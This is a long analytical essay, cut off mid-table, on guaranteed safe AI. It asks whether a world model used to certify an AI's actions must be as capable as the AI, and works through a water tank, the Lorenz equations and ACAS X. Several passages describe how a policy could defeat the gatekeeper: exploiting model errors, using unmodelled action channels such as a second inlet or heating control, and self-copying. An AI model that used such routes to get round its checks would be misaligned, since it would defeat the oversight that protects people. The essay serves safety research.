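# Must the world model that certifies an AI system be as capable as the system itself?

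## What a certifying world model is, and the dispute over how capable it must be

A certifying world model is a mathematical description of the world that engineers use to decide whether an AI system's actions are safe enough to allow. It is part of a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, in which a powerful AI system never acts on the world directly. Each of its outputs first goes to a gatekeeper, which uses the world model to predict the output's effects and blocks it unless the risk of harm is below a set limit.

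Researchers disagree about how much such a model has to contain. Some hold that it must capture the world about as well as the AI system it checks. Building it would then be roughly as hard as building the AI, and its makers would have as little reason to trust it as the AI itself. Others hold that a rough, cautious limit on harm is enough. People might then be able to use a modest model, which they can read and audit, to govern a system far more capable than they are.

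### The three parts of the design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave these proposals a common form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot show a system to be safe, because testers may miss important failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its precautions within a day. Developers in other safety-critical industries must show that their product meets a risk threshold under stated assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for advanced AI.

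Their design has three components. The world model predicts what would happen after a given output. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI system, or a single output of it, meets the specification. The scheme does not depend on how developers produced the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret its inner workings.

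The paper's appendix puts this in symbols. Let *S* be the set of states of the world, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. A policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, given what it has observed and done so far. A world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

where Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. For each state and action, then, *m* returns a set of distributions over what comes next. The specification gives every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the highest probability of disaster across that set. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

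Because *m* returns a set, it can represent uncertainty that modellers cannot express as a probability. They often cannot say how likely a person is to do a particular thing next, for example, but they may still be able to list the possible behaviours and require safety under all of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it is the main way to leave something unspecified in a model without making the model wrong about it.

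Most of the later argument depends on one clause in the definition, which says that all future effects relevant to the specification should be "modelled (and if feasible conservatively overapproximated)". A sound overapproximation is a model whose set of possible outcomes includes everything that can happen, and usually more. The modellers can leave out most of the world because only "relevant" effects have to be modelled, but somebody must first know which effects those are. Overapproximation is required only "if feasible", so a system could meet the definition with a model that is just a good estimate.

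### Checking a proof and trusting a model

The verifier can fairly clearly be weaker than the AI system it checks. Finding a proof may take an exceptional mathematician or machine, but checking one only requires following its steps patiently. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof. An earlier example is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula presented in 1997. The supplier of a program includes a proof that it obeys the host computer's safety rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes the gatekeeper similarly in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in which another co-author, Nora Ammann, defends the agenda. He says the AI system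 may do any computation, but it must supply a proof with its solution, and checking the proof is "a simple and cheap operation".

But a proof shows only that an action is safe according to the world model. If the model omits the way an action causes harm, a flawless proof will certify that harmful action, and a better checker would still pass it. Advocates sometimes move quickly from saying that the checker can be small to saying that the world model can be small, but the first is not evidence for the second.

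World models vary widely, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|
| 0 | No world model: assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
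| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical law |
| 5 | No world model: the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The levels are ranked by how strong the grounds are for believing the guarantee, not by how much knowledge they contain. A black-box simulator on level 1 might capture more of the world than anything above it, and level 5 requires no facts about the world at all.

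Engineers can sometimes write a good model by hand, as they have for aircraft controllers, and the authors place such work on level 4 or 5. They doubt that hand-built models of economies, ecosystems and human users can be accurate enough, so they turn to machine learning, such as language models that write probabilistic programs for people to audit. A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings. Level 4 requires immense computation to derive anything useful from physics. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law.

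### A tank with one inlet, and then two

A water tank example shows what a cautious model can and cannot do. The tank contains 50 units, overflows at 100, and has no outflow. An AI controller asks permission to leave the inlet open for a certain time, and the specification is that the tank must not overflow. The engineers know only that the inflow is between 0 and 3 units a minute; it is actually a steady 1. Their model therefore puts the level after *t* minutes between 50 and 50 + 3*t*, without specifying where in that range.

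If the controller requests ten minutes, the upper bound is 80, so the gatekeeper allows it and the tank ends at 60. If it requests twenty, the bound is 110, so the gatekeeper blocks it, although the tank would have ended at 70.

The model is sound here because the true level always lies inside the range. Its bound is loose, meaning that it is a true limit but lies far from the real worst case. The refusal at twenty minutes is a false alarm, the refusal of a safe action. The tank would really take 50 minutes to fill, but the gatekeeper refuses anything longer than 16 minutes and 40 seconds, so it needlessly refuses every request between those two lengths. If the engineers had known only that the inflow was below 1,000 units a minute, their model would have been just as sound, but the gatekeeper would have refused anything over three seconds. A limit like that is vacuous, because it forces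 the gatekeeper to refuse practically everything.

A figure for the capacity of the pipe was enough to make the model sound in this case, and nobody had to know why the inflow varies or what happens upstream. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Safety guarantees need soundness. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a claim that the temperature will stay below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. Ammann makes the same point in reply to Andrew Dickson, a critic who had argued that guarantees about the physical world would require detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. An exact forecast would require such data, but a range often does not.

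Suppose the tank also has a second inlet that the engineers never drew, which brings in 5 units a minute. The ten-minute request still gets a bound of 80 and is still permitted, but the tank reaches 110 and overflows. The refusal at twenty minutes is still correct, but only by luck, because the calculated bound of 110 no longer holds.

The water from the second pipe is an omitted effect, a real consequence that runs through something the world model does not represent. Caution about the first pipe does not reliably protect against it. With a wide enough range, the engineers would have refused the fatal request, but they had no way to tell how wide was enough. The problem is worse if the controller can open the second inlet itself, because the pipe is then an action channel, a route by which the policy can affect the world, and no part of the gatekeeper covers it.

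The formal condition that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a sound abstraction rules out this failure. The real system's state after one step, translated into the model's terms, must always be among the states the model allows one step after the translated starting state. With the second inlet open, the tank stands at 56 after one minute, while the model allows at most 53, so the abstraction is unsound from the first minute on. To verify the condition, though, an engineer needs a description of the real system that includes the pipe.

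### What an error rate does to a guarantee

Nobody can be certain of having drawn every pipe, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple rule for carrying that doubt into the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and the engineers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, they should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

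(1 − ε)^*n*.

The number falls quickly as *n* grows. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, it is about 0.37, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports an assurance of only about 37% over a thousand steps. Keeping 99% over the same run would require an ε of about one in 100,000. The 37% is a lower bound, since an error in the model need not lead to harm, but it is still too low to certify anything dangerous.

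One remedy in the paper is to certify the system for shorter periods. Over a hundred steps, the same model supports a guarantee of about 90%, and the system must then pass verification again or shut down. Another remedy is to compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and to hand control to a trusted backup when the two diverge.

The formula is also more optimistic than it looks, because it takes ε to be the chance of an error at a given step when none has occurred so far. If the engineers know only that each step, taken by itself, goes wrong at most one time in a thousand, and the errors may depend on each other in any way, the floor drops to 1 − *n*ε, which in this example is zero. Estimating ε is a bigger difficulty. Engineers might measure the error rate in ordinary operation, but that tells them little about the situations where the model is worst, and a policy that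 performs well by exploiting the model's mistakes will steer the system into those situations.

### The exchange of 2024

In a discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues on the web forum LessWrong, one critic judged the plan very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour to help. The critic was discussing the version David Dalrymple favours, in which the world model is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that it uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. The critic wrote that such a model's caution "doesn't seem to buy much", because most of the work is in getting a model that is any good at predicting the world. A model that cannot tell a dangerous output from a harmless one will force the gatekeeper to refuse both. The critic's example was computer code that might contain an undiscovered security hole, where telling the two apart seemed to take nearly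 as much intelligence as the AI system has. The critic expects the problems worth solving to resemble the tank with an inflow of up to 1,000 units.

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead drafters, replied that the world model does not have to predict as well as the AI system. It only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification, across the range of outputs the system may produce.

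The critic did not think this made the task easier. Variables that matter for safety can depend on arbitrary other variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. The critic compared it to asking for a text predictor that has to match the best models only on scientific papers written in lower case, which is as hard as matching them on all text.

The critic's argument seems right about prediction. The tank's exact level depends on the pump, the pump on the power grid, and the grid on the weather and on what people are cooking. The argument is weaker about bounds. All those causes affect the level through one pipe, so anyone who knows the pipe's capacity can bound the level without modelling anything upstream. The argument therefore holds where harm can arrive by many routes or by routes of unknown capacity, but fails where harm has to pass through a bottleneck that somebody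 has measured.

Skalse's examples fit this reading. One can prove that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable, given certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. One can also prove that a program will finish within a fixed time without predicting its inputs, or that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. He suggests that properties such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might likewise not need a very detailed model. But these proofs can use simple models partly because they assume an answer to the hard question. The bridge proof doesn't establish how strong the next earthquake will be, though seismologists can supply that number. It is harder to justify the assumptions for an AI system that looks for ways round a restriction, because a proof that it cannot copy itself covers only the routes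 for copying that the modellers thought of.

The critic accepted the examples but questioned their importance, because cryptographers and bridge engineers can already do these things with conventional tools. The critic wanted to be shown interesting cases that a purpose-built world model can check and those tools cannot. In a reply to Dalrymple and colleagues, the critic argued that a world model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be useless for checking anything, even if it were somehow fully interpretable. A useful model would have to be smarter or have "a wildly different capability profile".

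Skalse took the second option. He answered that GPT-3's abilities are wide but shallow, while certification mostly needs a model that is "narrow but deep", such as a detailed model of the human body for checking drugs. He conceded that some complex safety properties will probably require a very smart world model. But he claimed that choosing the specification and use well can remove a great deal of complexity. He said this demonstrably works on a small scale, and he saw no reason why it should stop working on a larger one. That last step is a hope, not the example the critic had asked for. However, the critic had not argued that such examples cannot exist, only that they could not imagine a plausible one.

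They also disagreed about caution. The critic asked how a gatekeeper that must account for a million different hypotheses about the world could ever allow anything. Skalse answered that hypotheses that disagree about the whole can agree about a part. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but one can be nearly certain that it has a door and a roof. This explains why a coarse model might work, and it fits the tank example well, since a million theories about the pump can share the same figure for the pipe. His other example, that the stock market will grow on average, gives less support. Growth can be expected with confidence, but a gatekeeper that had to allow for every hypothesis would also have to allow for a crash.

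Later critics raised the same issue. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted called it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous overapproximations are feasible. The commenter also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the method would cover. Ammann's essay limits the method to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. This scope makes the position easier to defend, but the essay doesn't estimate the fraction of work it covers.

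### Four meanings of "as capable"

Part of the trouble is that words like "smart" cover several properties that can vary independently. A certifying world model might have to match the AI system in breadth of knowledge, depth within one domain, accuracy of prediction, or computing power.

A world model may not need to be as broad as the system it certifies. Even if the controller of the tank was trained on every book ever printed, the model that checks it only needs to cover one pipe. But the model must cover every action channel through which the policy could cause the harm in question, so the breadth it needs depends on how many channels the designers leave open and how much the specification forbids. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm may depend on all sorts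 of facts. Their possible applications range from managing a data centre, where the model has to cover tenants, resources and secured hardware, to stabilising the climate, where it has to cover the climate and so must be much broader.

The world model may need more explanatory depth than the AI system. A policy can make good proposals by following patterns in data, without any explanation of why they work, but a guarantee requires that explanation. Skalse's model of the human body would have to provide one. The critic doubts whether anyone can build such a model without first having the kind of AI system that needs checking.

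The accuracy the model needs depends on the task. To allow ten minutes of filling, the engineers need to know that the inflow is at most 5 units a minute. To allow forty minutes, they need to know that it is at most 1.25, which is close to the true inflow of 1. The closer a useful action is to the limit of what is safe, the closer a sound bound must be to an exact forecast, and the stronger the critic's argument is. A poor model is enough for someone who only wants modest work from a powerful system.

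A world model can be much simpler than the system it certifies, but proving anything with it can still take a lot of computing power. Skalse observes that the rules of chess are much easier to learn than a policy that plays chess well, and he proposes to verify, relative to a model of the rules, that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. Finding that proof means searching through a vast number of possible sequences of moves. The critic made a related point about detailed simulations, which is that if a model takes too much computation to run on many inputs, proving anything about its predictions will be harder still. A strong and untrusted AI system can do the searching, since a small checker will catch its mistakes, and this is probably the most solid advantage in the whole design. Chess is also a favorable example because its rules are complete, so a model can state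 them without errors for the program to exploit. Where the model is learned from data, Skalse allows that some errors will remain and that the chess program "might be targeting these errors".

### The argument from dangerous plans

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by noting that, in the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. This would be impossible in an unpredictable world. They conclude that if AI systems can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

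The inference is reasonable and rebuts the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle, but it concedes a good deal to the critic. It relies on the dangerous system's competence to show that an accurate model can exist, so it establishes only that there can be a model about as good, for the purposes of that plan, as whatever the system itself relies on. It does not show that people could read such a model, or that they could build it before they had built the system. The authors come close to admitting this about models of people. They remark that an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, and they propose using nondeterminism instead. The argument also covers only harm that comes from reliable planning. An AI system can do damage through a side effect that it did not predict, and its competence is then no evidence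 that anybody could have predicted it.

The defender can answer with a different argument from the one in the paper. The planner has to find a course of action that works, which may take precise knowledge of many things, while the certifier only has to refuse it. If the plan needs a network connection at its fourth step, a certifier with a sound model of the connection can block it without understanding the plan's purpose. This works as long as the certifier knows of every route that the planner knows of. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a form of this condition in the agenda's scope. The method is meant for AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly, but "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", that is, by computation alone. A system that could do so might find a route that appears in nobody's model. The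 defender therefore also requires the certifier to keep up with the system it checks, but only in its knowledge of the available routes.

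## The Lorenz weather equations: a bound where no forecast is possible

The tank holds one quantity that only rises, which makes it easy to bound. The Lorenz weather equations, the best-known example of a system that nobody can forecast, are a harder test of the critic's argument. A page of algebra still gives a limit for them that holds forever. If a certifying world model had to predict as well as the best forecaster, it would be useless here, because even the best forecaster fails.

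Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted to know whether very-long-range weather forecasts were feasible. As a test case he took a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, and he reduced its motion to three equations:

*x*′ = *s*(*y* − *x*)

*y*′ = *x*(*r* − *z*) − *y*

*z*′ = *xy* − *bz*

The prime means a rate of change over time. The variable *x* measures how strongly the fluid circulates, and its sign gives the direction. The variable *y* is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and *z* is the distortion of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. Lorenz set *s* = 10, *r* = 28 and *b* = 8/3. The parameter *r* is the strength of the heating divided by the strength at which the fluid starts to circulate. Nothing in the equations is random, so the starting state determines every later state.

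### Two nearby starting points

Lorenz's computer ran the equations for 6,000 steps of 0.01 time units and printed the state at every peak of *z*. At step 2,639 it printed *x* = 12.9, *y* = 8.2 and *z* = 37.1. At step 5,262 the system returned to almost the same state, with *x* = 12.9, *y* = 8.3 and *z* = 37.2. A forecaster with slightly imprecise instruments could not have told the two states apart. The peaks of *z* after each state were as follows.

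| Peak | From step 2,639 | From step 5,262 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.1 | 37.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 7.8 |

In under five time units, the difference grew to more than half the range of the peaks in the irregular part of his run. By the next peak, the fluid was circulating in opposite directions in the two cases.

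In the idealised version of this pattern that Lorenz analysed, an error doubles with every circuit, which takes about 0.7 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only about ten circuits, or seven time units. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere behaves like this, no method can predict the sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of the present.

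### A sphere that traps the state

The same paper contains the idea behind a permanent bound. Lorenz pointed out that when a system has both damping and steady forcing, the damping can win once the state is far enough out, and every trajectory then ends up trapped in a limited region. For his own equations he shifted *z* by *r* + *s*, which is 38. So let

*S* = *x*² + *y*² + (*z* − 38)²,

the squared distance of the state from the point (0, 0, 38). Half its rate of change is *xx*′ + *yy*′ + (*z* − 38)*z*′. Substituting the three equations produces several products of variables, but they cancel. The second equation contributes −*xyz* and the third +*xyz*. The terms in *xy* come to 10 + 28 − 38 = 0, which is the reason for choosing 38. What remains is

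½*S*′ = −10*x*² − *y*² − (8/3)*z*² + (304/3)*z*.

Now add *S* to both sides:

½*S*′ + *S* = 1444 − 9*x*² − (5/3)*z*² + (76/3)*z*.

The right-hand side is largest when *x* = 0 and *z* = 7.6, where it equals about 1540.3. Hence

½*S*′ ≤ 1540.3 − *S*.

*S* falls whenever it is above 1540.3. The square root of 1540.3 is about 39.25, so a state that starts within 39.25 of the centre stays there, and one that starts outside approaches that region exponentially fast. Either way, *z* settles at or below 38 + 39.25, or about 77.3. This bound doesn't require knowing the exact starting state, and it is no looser after a million time units than after one.

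The limit is sound but loose. The highest *z* in Lorenz's printout is 48.3, on the first swing of the run. Goluskin looked for the true peak in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization* (2018) by following the trajectories that leave the origin, and his result works out to 48.36. A gatekeeper relying on the sphere could certify that *z* stays below 100, but not that it stays below 60, although that is also true.

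A different shape fixes this and needs a smaller model. Let *T* = *y*² + (*z* − 28)², which leaves out *x*. Every term containing *x* cancels in ½*T*′, and the same steps as before give ½*T*′ ≤ 836.3 − *T*. This limits *z* to 28 + 28.9, or 56.9, which proves the claim that *z* stays below 60. The bound is a cylinder in the space of the three variables, and Goluskin cites earlier work for it.

The terms in *x* cancel because, in the plane of *y* and *z*, *x* only rotates the state around the point (0, 28), without changing its distance from that point. The limit of 56.9 therefore holds however *x* varies, and engineers could delete the first equation and treat *x* as nondeterministic without weakening the limit. The critic's point about arbitrary dependencies holds here for forecasts, since *z* depends on *x* and nobody can predict *z* for long, but a bound on *z* can ignore *x*.

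Ignoring the first equation limits how tight the bound can be. Suppose something could set *x* at will. It could hold *z* at 5.6 while the distance from (0, 28) rose towards 28.9, then make *x* very large for an instant and swing the state to the top, where *z* is close to 56.9. No proof that leaves out the first equation can give an upper limit on *z* below that value, so certifying "*z* stays below 50" requires modelling *x*.

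Ammann's exclusion of chaotic domains seems stricter than necessary for specifications this simple, since the Lorenz system is chaotic and a limit on the size of its state is easy to prove. The proof does need damping. Without it, small pushes in the right direction could carry the state further and further out, and no such limit would exist. A specification can also concern something that the limit doesn't settle, such as which way the fluid will be circulating at time 50. Certifying that about the uncontrolled fluid would take a forecast.

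### Adding a controller

So far nothing has been trying to make *z* large. Suppose that an AI controller may add a push to the three rates of change, in any direction it likes and varying from moment to moment, but with a total strength of at most 1. If the push is (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃), half the rate of change of *S* gains the term *xu*₁ + *yu*₂ + (*z* − 38)*u*₃. That term is greatest when the push has full strength and points directly away from the centre, and it then equals the distance from the centre, √*S*. So

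½*S*′ ≤ 1540.3 − *S* + √*S*.

The right-hand side is negative once √*S* exceeds about 39.75, so the limit on *z* rises only from 77.3 to about 77.8. The cylinder's limit rises by a similar amount, to about 57.5.

These figures hold for every controller, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its push. The controller could be a fixed timetable, a person with a joystick, or a planner that can forecast the system perfectly. The engineers need to know only that the push never exceeds 1. They don't have to read the policy, test it, or match its skill.

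The allowance can also be much more generous. For a push of strength up to *p*, the sphere's radius becomes

½(*p* + √(*p*² + 4 × 1540.3)),

and *z* stays below 100 as long as *p* is no more than about 37. That is a lot of freedom. In a control example in *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (2013), a constant push on *z* of about 29 is enough to end the chaos and let the system settle at a fixed point. A gatekeeper with this specification could approve a great variety of useful and drastic interventions without looking at the controller once.

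### A model of what usually happens

The sphere and the cylinder are coarse models of the worst case. One could also build a coarse model of the typical case by watching the system and summarising its behaviour. After the first swing, Lorenz's printout has 82 more peaks of *z*, the highest of which is 45.0. An engineer with this record might conclude that *z* practically never exceeds 46. That accurately describes 60 time units of undisturbed behaviour, and it is a tighter limit than any the algebra above can prove.

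It is a poor basis for certifying a controller. Lorenz noticed that a peak near 38.5 leads to a close pass by the origin and then to an exceptionally large peak. A controller could therefore produce a high *z* just by nudging one peak towards 38.5 and waiting. The sensitivity that prevents forecasting also means that an early nudge can be tiny. Its effect roughly doubles with each circuit, so a shift of about 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten circuits.

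Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1990), in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets*, used a small, carefully chosen change in one parameter to bring a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state, even with slight noise and small errors in the controller's model. In *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), steering reached one target in about 10 time units, a billion times faster than the 10¹⁰ an undisturbed trajectory would typically take. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first laboratory confirmation of the method.

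Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, steered the three-equation system itself. A plot of the system looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction of circulation, and an undisturbed state switches between the wings at irregular intervals. They aimed to keep it in one wing. Every eight steps, the controller received noisy measurements of the true state and ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast switched wings, the controller applied a push of fixed size at each of the next seven steps, in a direction set by the difference between a forecast that switched and one that did not. Pushes of size 0.05 kept the system in the chosen wing. With longer forecasts, pushes smaller than 3% of the measurement error were enough, while pushes in random directions were ineffective.

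This experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of coarse model. A model based on records of the undisturbed system would have predicted that it visits both wings, and the controller made that prediction false. The worst-case limits still held. A push of 0.05 in every step of 0.01 time units amounts to a strength of 5, and at that strength the sphere still limits *z* to below 80 and the cylinder limits it to just under 60. The certifier's job is much easier than the controller's in this case, because Miyoshi and Sun's controller needed good forecasts over about four circuits and the proof needs none.

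Later work has made such controllers more efficient and extended them to larger systems. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small pushes to avoid extreme events in another of Lorenz's models, although the controller had only partial, imperfect observations of the system. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), controllers that predicted further ahead needed smaller pushes. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed a version of model predictive control, an established engineering method, for the three Lorenz equations and compared it with Miyoshi and Sun's approach. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learned controller nearly restored the original pattern of motion of an eight-variable system whose forcing had changed. All these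 controllers serve harmless ends, such as keeping the weather mild. But the mathematics would also allow someone to use the same technique to seek out extremes, and a record of undisturbed behaviour would then underestimate the danger.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

The sphere and the cylinder depend on somebody spotting a convenient shape. Goluskin had a computer do the searching. It looks for a polynomial *V* and the smallest number *C* that satisfy two conditions at every possible state, for some positive constant λ:

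*V* ≥ *z* and *C* − *V* − λ*V*′ ≥ 0.

Under the second condition, *V* falls whenever it exceeds *C*, so *V* settles at or below *C*, and by the first condition *z* does too. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is intractable in general, so the computer instead requires each expression to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition that it can check.

Goluskin reports his limits on *z* as multiples of 27. Multiplied out, they are 56.9 for polynomials of degree 2, the same as the cylinder, 48.45 for degree 4, and 48.36 for degree 6, which agrees with the true peak to every digit shown. Ten million steps of simulation from random starting points produced extremes that matched the true ones to only one or two digits, because the largest values occur on trajectories that a random start rarely follows closely. So for this system, searching for a proof gave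 a more accurate worst case than extensive simulation did.

Because the computer rounds its numbers, Goluskin does not claim that these bounds are rigorously proven, but this can be fixed. *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016) used error-tracking arithmetic to get rigorous limits on long-run averages of the same system, all of them exact or within 1% of exact. For certification, it matters more that the limit of 48.36 relies on all three equations and is for the system left alone. A controller with free command of *x* could take *z* almost to 56.9, as shown above, so the limit would then be wrong. Engineers could include the permitted pushes in the search as extra variables, but that would make the search larger.

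The main obstacle is the size of the problem. A polynomial of degree 6 in three variables has 84 coefficients to choose. With nine variables and degree 8 there are 24,310, and with a hundred variables and degree 6 there are about 1.7 billion, before any savings from symmetry. Goluskin bounded the energy of disturbances in a nine-variable model of a fluid on the verge of turbulence. The upper bound fell from 2.146 at degree 2 to 1.112 at degree 8, while the highest value found in simulation was 1.039. The bound was still improving at degree 8, but the calculations at degree 10 were too inaccurate to report. He describes high-dimensional systems as a practical challenge that calls for more scalable methods.

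The newest work applies to a similar range of systems. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (Parker and Goluskin, 2025) bounds the rates at which nearby trajectories separate, and therefore how fast forecasts go bad. The bounds hold for every trajectory of a system and can be found without computing any of them. In an example with six variables, they are accurate to several digits. Parker and Goluskin write that the method works if the number of variables and the degree "are not prohibitive".

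The computation needed to find a coarse bound grows far more slowly with the size of the system than the computation for a tight one. A polynomial of degree 2 in a hundred variables has only 5,151 coefficients, so a computer might still find a loose bound when a tight one is infeasible. This gives some support to those who defend modest world models, provided that the specification leaves enough room between its limit and the true worst case. If the two are close, the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the system.

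### Where the equations and the push limit come from

The proofs above start from the three equations, which Lorenz himself did not trust very far as a description of a fluid. He had cut an infinite series down to three terms and warned that the solutions "cannot be expected to resemble" those of the fuller equations when convection is strong. At *r* = 28, the heating is 28 times the level at which circulation begins. So although the limit of 77.3 is certain for the equations, it is probably worthless for a real layer of fluid, which has modes of motion that the equations leave out.

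Even if the equations had the right form, somebody would have to measure the numbers in them. The cylinder's limit on *z* is about 2.03 times the heating, *r*. To certify that *z* stays below 60, the engineers must be sure that *r* is no more than about 29.5, a margin of only 5%. If *z* only has to stay below 100, they can tolerate any constant *r* up to 49. A looser specification lets them know the heater less precisely, as it did with the pipe in the tank example.

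The limit on the push is harder to justify, because it is a claim about everything the controller can reach. The 1990 steering method changed a parameter rather than pushing the state directly. Suppose the engineers limit the direct push to 1 but leave the heating control on the same network. Raising *r* by 1 adds *x* to the rate of change of *y*, and *x* reaches about 20 even in the undisturbed system. The controller could then push *y* by up to about 20 through a channel that the proof does not cover. The engineers have to inspect the wiring to rule this out.

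## Aircraft collision avoidance: a simple model checks a complex policy

Researchers have applied this idea to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from a computer-optimised table that is far too large for anyone to read. The researchers checked the table against a model of motion that can be written in a few lines of algebra.

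The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which was then compulsory on all large passenger aircraft. ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It can issue 16 different vertical advisories to a single pair of aircraft, such as "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" or "do not climb". It can also show "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

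To make the table, engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which gives probabilities for how each aircraft may climb, descend or turn. A computer then worked out which advice scores best on average, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, angle, height and previous advice, and the system interpolates between them. No person chose the individual decisions, so checking the table poses a problem similar to checking a neural network.

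### Safe regions from a few lines of algebra

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe a much simpler model in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It tracks only the horizontal distance between the aircraft, their difference in height and their vertical speeds, leaving out engines, wings and weather. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, but its vertical acceleration is nondeterministic, so the pilot may follow an advisory in any way that meets a minimum standard.

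Suppose ACAS X tells the pilot to climb. Let *v* be the present climb rate and *u* the advised one, both measured relative to the intruder, and let *a* be the smallest acceleration that counts as compliance, usually a quarter of gravity (g/4). After *t* seconds, the slowest compliant pilot has gained a height of

*H*(*t*) = *vt* + ½*at*² until the climb rate reaches *u*, and

*H*(*t*) = *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/2*a* from then on.

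Any other compliant pilot will be at least as high. If the intruder starts *r* feet ahead and *h* feet above, and the distance closes at *c* feet a second, the advisory is safe as long as, at every time *t*,

|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h* − *H*(*t*) < −100.

Whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be more than 100 feet below the lowest height the pilot could have reached. The condition for descents is the same with the signs reversed. The team also proved that any straight-line encounter reduces to a head-on one.

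Checking every future moment for billions of entries would be impractical, so the researchers worked out the boundary of the safe region by hand, as a short list of cases. They used a theorem prover to show that this list is equivalent to checking every moment, and that aircraft which start in a safe region and receive only advisories that pass the test never have a near collision. Checking one table entry then takes simple arithmetic. The safe regions don't depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for the next version.

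### What the comparison found

The team's first paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* (2015), checked about 4.5 million head-on situations. Jeannin and colleagues then covered the whole grid of a newer version of the table. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, they classed 97.7% of the points as "safe or unresolvable". They classed the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, as counterexamples, where the table's advice fails the test but some other advisory would pass.

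The 97.7% includes points where no advisory passes, so it is not a rate of agreement. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted those points separately in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The last two rows below use their figures for a three-second delay and free acceleration of up to g/3, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Comparison | Points checked | Table's advice passes | Another advisory would pass | No advisory passes |
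|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on encounters, immediate response | 4.46 million | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
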